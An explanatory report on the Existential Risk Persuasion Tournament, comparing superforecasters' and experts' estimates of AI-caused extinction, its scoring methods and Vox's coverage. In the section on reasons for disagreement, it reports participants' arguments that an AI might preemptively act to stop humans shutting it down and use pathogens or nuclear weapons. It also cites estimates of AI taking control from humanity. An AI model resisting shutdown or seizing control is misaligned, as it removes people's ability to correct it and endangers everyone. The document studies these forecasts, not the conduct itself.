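# Superforecasters and experts on AI extinction risk: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and Vox's coverage of it

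## The tournament, its results and the question Vox asked

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated the chances that humanity would suffer a catastrophe, or die out, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Just under half of the participants were experts on particular dangers, such as artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records of predicting near-term world events.

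The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Participants spent months reading and answering one another's arguments, with prizes for the best contributions, but hardly changed their forecasts. When FRI published the results in July 2023, Vox journalist Dylan Matthews asked whether readers should believe any of these numbers.

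### Who the superforecasters are

The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2011 and 2015, his Good Judgment Project entered members of the public in government-funded forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of events such as a foreign election result, a move in the price of gold or an outbreak of protests in a particular country. Every question had an answer within about two years, so the researchers could check the forecasts against what happened and rank the forecasters by accuracy. They called the most accurate ones superforecasters.

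Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helps run FRI, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that research supports the view that superforecasters remain accurate on short-run questions. He made a more guarded claim about experts, saying that ordinary people in forecasting tournaments matched them, and perhaps beat them, in some domains.

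Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't be scored this way, because the answer may not be known until then, and if humanity does die out, nobody will be left to score them. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to it.

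The tournament also had little earlier work to build on. Many people quoted a table of probabilities in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, but these were one person's estimates. Other estimates appeared in blogs, op-eds and think-tank reports, and Karger found that their definitions of AI risk ranged from public annoyance with AI to human extinction. FRI therefore spent about six months writing definitions before asking anyone for estimates.

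### How the tournament worked

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Every participant forecast these outcomes for the main sources of risk. Each also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost, and could choose to answer more.

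The tournament had 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on extinction risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and this report uses that count. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The two numbers appear to be swapped, since she reports in the same write-up that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Matthews also gives 88.

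The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. FRI put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the different fields. Team members read one another's forecasts, commented on them and revised their own.
3. FRI then combined the two kinds of team, so that superforecasters and experts argued directly. Each combined team wrote a wiki setting out its forecasts and the reasons for them.
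4. Each team read another team's wiki and revised its forecasts a last time.

Participants voted on which comments were most useful, and the winners received $1,000 prizes. FRI scored forecasts beyond 2030 using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Karger estimated that the participants wrote more than five million words.

### What the forecasters concluded

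The figures below are medians. The AI rows compare superforecasters with AI experts only, while the all-cause rows compare them with experts of every kind. The AI figures and the superforecasters' all-cause figures come from Hadshar. The experts' all-cause figures, which cover 2100 only, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
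|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Catastrophe, all causes | All experts | – | – | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
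| Extinction, all causes | All experts | – | – | 6% |

FRI asked about the totals in separate questions, so they are not sums of the individual risks. Some secondary accounts wrongly give the AI experts' extinction estimate as 3.9%, but FRI's figure is 3%. At one point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger quotes 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates for AI, but those are the totals for all causes.

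The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. It is nearly 40 times as high for 2050 and 200 times as high for 2030. Small changes in such tiny probabilities (0.0001% is one in a million) can change the ratios a lot, but the pattern suggests that the superforecasters placed more of the risk they saw late in the century. Which comparison matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would do will get an answer eight times larger with the experts' figure for 2100. Luisa Rodriguez mentioned in the interview that Matt Clancy, who had tried to work out whether the benefits of science outweigh the dangers it creates, got very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used.

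Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger took their agreement on this risk, the only one with a long historical record, as evidence against the idea that experts simply overestimate small probabilities. The groups disagreed again about nuclear extinction by 2100, which nuclear experts put at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%.

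The superforecasters did not dismiss AI risk either. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they were asked, in a survey after the tournament, how to split $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks.

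The experts' median date for the arrival of an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. This 14-year difference is real but modest compared with the gap on extinction. The groups differed far more on such systems' economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

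In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts, of whom fewer than 25 replied, it rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups made the same assumption about timing. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', though that multiple is unreliable because so few experts replied.

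The teams' write-ups suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Participants with low estimates stressed the practical difficulty of killing everybody. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down, and that humans would fight back. They also expected regulators to keep dangerous systems away from critical infrastructure. Participants with high estimates answered that an AI might use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, that it might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down, and that it would need to succeed only once. They expected companies and governments to hand over control because doing so would be efficient.

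Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### Matthews's article in Vox

FRI released its results on 10 July 2023 in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), a report of more than 700 pages by Karger and nine co-authors. The same day, Vox published Matthews (2023), *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, which opened with the totals for all causes and called them "astonishingly large risks". On the experts' figures, humanity was less likely to reach 2100 than a man newly diagnosed with prostate cancer was to live another five years.

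On AI, Matthews reported the AI experts' 3% and a figure of 2% from experts on other risks, but not the superforecasters' 0.38%. He showed the size of the dispute instead with FRI's comparison between the third of all participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. Both groups included experts and superforecasters. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 11% in the concerned group and 0.115% among the sceptics. That hundredfold gap is much wider than the one between experts and superforecasters because FRI sorted people by their answers.

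Matthews then asked, "should you believe any of it?" and gave several reasons for doubt, two of them about the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their status on questions that resolved within two years, and FRI conceded that nobody knew whether such accuracy extends to longer periods. They had also earned it between 2011 and 2015, and methods that worked then might not work now.

Matthews also questioned high estimates of AI risk. He pointed out that both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but that it was also the threat people understood least, and suggested that estimates would fall as knowledge grew. This is the article's weakest argument. Comparing different threats at one moment cannot show how the estimate for any single threat changes over time, and the tournament's numbers do not fit the pattern well. People have far more experience with nuclear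 weapons than with engineered pathogens, yet the superforecasters rated nuclear extinction about seven times as likely.

Matthews also worried about groupthink, because many participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in extinction risks to which Matthews also belongs. Matthews also cited an argument from financial markets by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish. If investors expected human-level AI soon, they would expect to be much richer and would see less need to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract their money. Rates in mid-2023 were not extraordinarily high, so investors apparently did not expect human-level AI soon. Matthews responded that markets had failed to foresee the pandemic in December 2019. The argument is also only about when human-level AI will arrive, and the post-tournament survey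 suggests that disagreement about dates accounts for only a small part of the dispute.

The article endorsed neither group. Matthews hoped that the questions due to resolve in 2024 would show whose judgement was better. Those questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Matthews (2024) returned to the dispute in March 2024, when the institute published a follow-up study, and again did not take a side.

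### The argument for trusting the superforecasters

Neither Matthews nor FRI gives a full argument for preferring the superforecasters' number. The argument below is reconstructed from reasons that they and the participants mention in passing.

1. The superforecasters' record of accuracy carries over to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction.
2. The tournament drew out their considered judgement on that question.
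3. A low starting estimate is the right default for a claim of this kind.

If all three hold, a reader with no special knowledge should put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 much closer to 0.38% than to 3%.

The first premise is that good forecasting is a general skill. Without it, there is little reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate more weight than the opinion of other thoughtful amateurs. Superforecasters have shown that they can weigh evidence and assign sensible probabilities on unfamiliar subjects, and on this view they can do the same for human extinction. Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but says there is limited evidence that they are accurate on technical subjects, distant dates and unprecedented events.

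The second premise rests on the design of the XPT. Survey respondents give whatever number comes to mind, but the superforecasters had months to answer, wrote out their reasons, had an incentive to argue well, and spent a stage in teams with the experts. If their estimates were low because nobody had explained the danger to them, that stage should have raised them, but they heard the case and were not persuaded. An obstinate group would also have kept its estimates low, however, so the lack of movement supports the superforecasters only if they took the experts' arguments seriously.

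The third premise concerns the forecaster's starting point. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong. Someone who starts from that history will want strong evidence before putting the risk much above zero. FRI found that the sceptical participants reasoned this way and thought that extraordinary claims about AI needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned participants started by assuming that a more intelligent species or civilisation will overpower its competitors, and they wanted the sceptics to explain why AI would be an exception. When there is little direct evidence, a forecast depends mostly on its starting point, and forecasting skill cannot easily correct a bad one. This makes the third premise the hardest of the three to test, and possibly the one that affects the conclusion most.

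The rival argument is that people who know the technology see dangers that generalists miss. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters proved themselves in fairly regular times, on fairly regular geopolitical questions. If AI is changing so fast that only those at the frontier can follow it, he said, the superforecasters' habits may mislead them, and a reader should listen to the specialists. The agreement over asteroids supports this argument a little, because it suggests that the experts can handle small probabilities when they have data.

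Yet knowledge of AI cannot explain most of the gap. Experts on other risks, including nuclear and biological ones, gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI, closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Extinction also depends on much that AI researchers do not study, including how governments respond, how pathogens spread and how well scattered populations survive. Karger declined to say which group was right and warned against assuming that the truth lies between them, since both estimates could be too high or both too low.

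## Whether a record on short-term questions carries over to extinction

The argument for trusting the superforecasters starts from their good record on short-term questions. In the best-known comparison, forecasters from the Good Judgment Project beat US intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. That margin probably overstates the difference in skill, because the project pooled its forecasters' answers with a purpose-built algorithm, while the analysts used a prediction market with little trading. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, which is still impressive for people without classified information.

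The superforecasters' advantage over other amateurs is better established. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on AI and human judgement, gives an error score of 0.146 for superforecasters' pooled forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters (lower is better). Tournament questions are much tidier than real problems, according to the paper, because their writers pick events with a deadline and a checkable outcome. The XPT's extinction question also has a deadline (2100) and a precise threshold (5,000 survivors), so this difference matters less there than how far off the deadline is and how unlike past events extinction would be.

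The extinction question covered 78 years, whereas the superforecasters earned their name between 2011 and 2015 on questions about events at most two years away. A forecaster can often do well on a two-year question by assuming that things will stay roughly as they are and adjusting for the news. That approach may be of little use for predicting the effects, over several decades, of a technology that does not yet exist. In their peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues acknowledge "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve" with rare or unprecedented events.

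### Why extinction forecasts build no track record

More practice will not easily fix this. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said there is very little research on how accurately people forecast improbable events, because such events hardly ever happen. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, the event will probably not happen, and nobody will learn whose estimate was closer.

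Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence that the superforecasters judged AI extinction risk better than the AI experts did. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2100, and the AI experts gave 97%. A standard way to compare two forecasters is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the ratio will be 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour. A reader who began by thinking either group equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. Humanity would have to survive about 86 independent dangers of this kind, with the same pair of estimates for each, before the odds reached ten to one. Extinction caused by AI would favour the experts by about eight to one.

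In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, a ratio of about 3.7 in the experts' favour. That ratio would move the same undecided reader to 79% confidence in the experts. The reader would have to see about 50 of those dangers survived to move equally far towards the superforecasters.

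The Olympiad result shows that the experts had a better idea of how soon AI would do hard mathematics, but it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. For AI to cause extinction, developers would have to build far more capable systems, those systems would have to act against people on their own or for someone else, the safeguards would have to fail, and the killing would have to reach almost everyone on Earth. A forecaster can be badly wrong about the speed of progress and still be right about the other steps. In the post-tournament survey, even when FRI told superforecasters to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 was only 1%.

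### How the first resolved questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute compared superforecasters, experts answering questions in their own fields, and a sample of educated members of the public.

The superforecasters and experts had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

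The tournament's short-term results weaken the argument that the superforecasters' record is a reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk to the experts'. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts, even over a period close to the one on which they built their reputation. They did match specialists in the specialists' own fields, which suggests a general skill. The two groups also shared teams in the later stages of the tournament, so the scores do not compare superforecasters and experts working separately.

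Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Such questions barely separate good forecasters from bad ones, and survival to 2100 would fail to separate them for the same reason. Pooling forecasts helped more than belonging to either group. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, but this was still not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend.

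Relative to the experts, the superforecasters did worst on questions about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio favouring experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
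| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

All four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so a single misjudgement of that pace could have skewed every forecast in the column. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would give odds of about 65 to one in favour of the experts.

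The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate only on AI, so their better AI scores may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

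FRI also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-run questions was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results support neither the low estimates nor the high ones. But the test was weak, because with only 38 questions, many of them uninformative, a real relationship could easily have gone undetected.

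Karger had expected this. In the same 2024 interview, before the scoring, he said the results would probably be "muddled", with experts perhaps ahead on AI. FRI had already found that the median forecasts of the most and least worried thirds of participants were far apart on hardly any short-run questions. If people who disagree about extinction make similar forecasts for the next two years, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about extinction. Karger said it was "completely wishful thinking" to hope that short-run results would settle that disagreement.

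Matthews returned to the tournament in September 2025, in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*. The article begins with two observers who had recently changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general intelligence in AI, had come to expect general intelligence sooner, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had grown more doubtful that models would soon learn on the job as people do. Matthews asked how someone who knows less than either is supposed to choose between them, and presented FRI's work as one of the most promising ways to settle such disputes. The rest of the headline says that the forecasters "were all wrong". That is fair to the AI results in one sense, because neither group gave any of the four outcomes in the table even odds, but it omits that the experts gave them, on average, two and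 a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters gave it, but if he has not, the superforecasters' probability for the actual outcome will have been only about 1.09 times the experts'.

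### Forecasts made since the tournament

The XPT forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and superforecasters might have learned from their misses. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared more recent predictions with 18 months of results and found the same ranking. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

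Many of these forecasts came from a panel that FRI set up to track expectations about AI. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

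Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral scorer, but he includes his own misses. He also guessed too low on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, predicting 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were fairly close on most of the other tests, though they guessed 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Underestimating AI is therefore common, but some groups have avoided it on some questions.

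Technical expertise did not reliably prevent people from underestimating AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. However, Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet. The XPT superforecasters were sceptical largely about whether capable AI would lead to upheaval in the world, and events have not so far proved them wrong about that.

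Hadshar reports a result from the post-tournament survey that gives a rough idea of how far the misses on speed should move the 0.38%. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters put extinction at 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200, so they thought the danger would keep accumulating after such systems arrived. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, nearly 70 years will remain before 2100, which might justify an estimate between 1% and 3% on the superforecasters' own reasoning. None of them made that forecast, but the extrapolation suggests that correcting their views on speed alone could close much of the gap with the experts' original 3%. The experts' estimate would rise too, since they put extinction at 6% by 2100 assuming AGI by 2070.

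### Skilled forecasters who gave high estimates

Like the superforecasters in the XPT, the small forecasting team Samotsvety has a strong record. In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, it published estimates that included a 25% chance that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would take control from humanity by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first.

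That figure is not directly comparable with 0.38%, because a takeover need not kill anyone, let alone reduce the population below 5,000. One reader, commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, thought the gap was still too wide to be explained by wording alone, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and had more technical expertise. If so, their estimates are some evidence that good forecasters become more worried as they learn more about AI. But it is just as possible that forecasters who were already worried chose to spend their time on it.

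Samotsvety's members also disagree with one another. In Samotsvety (2024), six of them estimated the chance that AI would cause at least a million deaths within about a decade, and their answers ran from 1% to 40%. The member who gave the highest figure assumed a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it does not, counting wars fought with AI (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%). Another wrote of wavering between 0.2% and 20%. People with proven skill can therefore differ on this subject as much as the superforecasters and experts did, and an outsider cannot tell from their skill which of them to believe.

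Karger advised decision-makers to run their analysis with each group's forecast instead of choosing which group to trust. If the conclusion stays the same, the dispute does not matter for that decision. If it changes, they should admit that they are uncertain. The conclusion does change in Matt Clancy's study, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Karger's advice is sound for a policy analyst, but it does not help a reader who wants to know how likely extinction is.

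### AI forecasters and the same doubt

AI systems have built up a record on short-term questions since 2022. In July 2026 FRI announced that they had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best humans. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete, and he has since been working with an AI forecasting company. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

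Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI systems now match superforecasters. Its paper *Not So Fast* argues that the leading systems may be repackaging prediction-market prices. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based sources. The company has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its objection is serious for extinction, where forecasters have no reliable market price to draw on.

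The Forecasting Research Institute has nonetheless begun to use AI systems to forecast catastrophe. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in September. Four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2100, AI experts in the XPT gave 12% and superforecasters gave 2.13%. A newer panel of experts gave 5%.

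The models' agreement with the XPT's experts may not be strong evidence about extinction, even if the models forecast ordinary questions as well as superforecasters do. FRI takes the models seriously because of their score on ForecastBench, but relying on that score requires the same inference from ordinary questions to unprecedented ones that is in doubt for humans. The models' estimates may also come from published work, including the XPT itself, in which case their agreement with the experts adds little.

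*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes how FRI is trying to find where the models stop forecasting well. About a year earlier, the institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. They are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. To measure the decline in accuracy more precisely, FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on to see the effect.

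No such replay exists for the forecasts on the dashboard, which differ between models. Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra put it at 7.5%. If none happens by then, the result will favor Claude Opus 5's forecast by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

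## Incentives, question wording and the choice of participants

The second premise of the argument for trusting the superforecasters is that 0.38% was their considered judgement. Forecasting tournaments usually get considered judgements by paying for accuracy, but that doesn't work when the event is human extinction.

### Paying for forecasts of extinction

Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters minimise their expected score by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks extinction has a 3% chance, and says so, has an expected score of 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291. Saying 0% instead would raise it only slightly, to 0.03 × 1² = 0.0300.

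That calculation assumes that somebody will be around to apply the penalty after extinction. If nobody is, forecasts are scored only in futures where humanity survives, and the penalty there is 0.0009 for saying 3% and 0 for saying 0%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore say 0% whatever they believed. It is also hard, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, to make people care about winning $10 for being right about 2100.

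FRI therefore paid for different things on different questions. It set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, which depended on the accuracy of short-run forecasts. For the long-run risks, it asked each participant for three numbers:

1. their own estimate, with no payment for accuracy
2. a prediction of what the superforecasters would say
3. a prediction of what the experts on that risk would say

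FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for closely predicting the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts without seeing them. The 0.38% and 3% figures are medians of participants' own forecasts, so reciprocal scoring did not directly reward anyone for those estimates.

The argument for the method, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that forecasters who expect everyone else to aim at the truth will aim at it too, so that their answers match. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, show how this could go wrong. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing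 their answer alone. If two of them know that the third always does the work, they have to do it too in order to match, but only if they all believe that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer.

Superforecasters and AI experts gave different answers, and participants could see the disagreement in the team discussions. Someone who put the risk at 10% but knew roughly what superforecasters thought would have earned more by predicting a superforecaster median below 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards accurate guesses about the consensus, so it rewards accurate guesses about the risk only when the consensus is sound.

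Suppose a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others. According to the 2021 paper, their best single answer is an average of their own estimate and the consensus they expect, in the proportions α to π. With equal weights, someone who believes 10% and expects the others to say 0.4% should answer 5.2%. In the paper's model, a forecaster's own estimate and the consensus they expect are the same, because every forecaster starts with unbiased information about the truth. The XPT avoided some of this distortion by asking people for their own estimates separately.

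Karger and colleagues recognise that people might adjust their answers if they expect the others to be biased. They reply that forecasters with strong records are well calibrated, so nobody should expect much bias from them. For extinction questions, this assumes that a good short-term record carries over to forecasts about extinction. That assumption is also the first premise of the argument for trusting the superforecasters, so reciprocal scoring can't provide independent support for it.

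Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment on ordinary questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid-19 cases, a little under four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group that winners would be drawn at random. Median errors, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal-scoring group and −0.34 for the control group (lower is better). On a secondary measure, which scored the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring for accuracy.

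Asking people to predict superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as asking them to predict events, but the questions were ones on which the superforecasters were accurate. The control group's result may matter more for the XPT. People in that group had no reward for accuracy and did worse, and the tournament's headline estimates carried no such reward either. The comparison is imperfect because XPT participants had other reasons to make an effort. A recruitment notice, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and teammates read and voted on one another's comments.

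FRI also found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This seems to support the superforecasters, because Karger and colleagues had written in their March 2022 proposal that skill at predicting forecasters and skill at predicting events were highly correlated, at least in the short run. But they also recommended treating such measures "warily, as imperfect proxies", and the finding may have a more mundane explanation. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, those whose own views lie near the two medians will predict them best. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and assumes everyone agrees will be fairly close to both 0.38% and 3%, while someone who puts it at 20% and assumes the same will be far from both.

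In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This error counts against their judgement of people, but it is only weak evidence about AI.

Karger and colleagues use the same observation in the journal article to explain why four months of argument changed so few minds. The forecasts of ideal reasoners who shared their evidence should have converged. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. As support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

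That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since people who expect the danger to come from systems built in the 2040s have no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. If the proposed mechanism is real, it applies to everybody. A superforecaster who said 0.38% was as safe from embarrassment as an expert who said 3%, so the lack of feedback is no reason to prefer the lower number.

### Percentages, odds and definitions

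The wording of a question could change the answer far more than months of debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the same risks as percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so Karger first wondered what the tournament had added.

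In a follow-up survey, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chances of extinction and of extinction caused by AI by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, reductions by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

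The survey changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. At least part of the effect came from the examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the rarest ones, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been using the lowest available number to mean "very unlikely".

The answers given as odds are not obviously better either. Superforecasters and experts both put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone, where history is some guide, at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's figure for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is about 600 times smaller. Examples can also raise estimates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her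 answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the true figure was about 1 in 50,000.

As of that September 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably be less suggestible than the public, since many of the experts had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. Superforecasters also gave tiny numbers when answering in percentages, putting AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%. But the effect on the public was so big that even a much smaller effect on skilled people could be large. If odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 only tenfold, it would fall from 0.38% to 0.038%.

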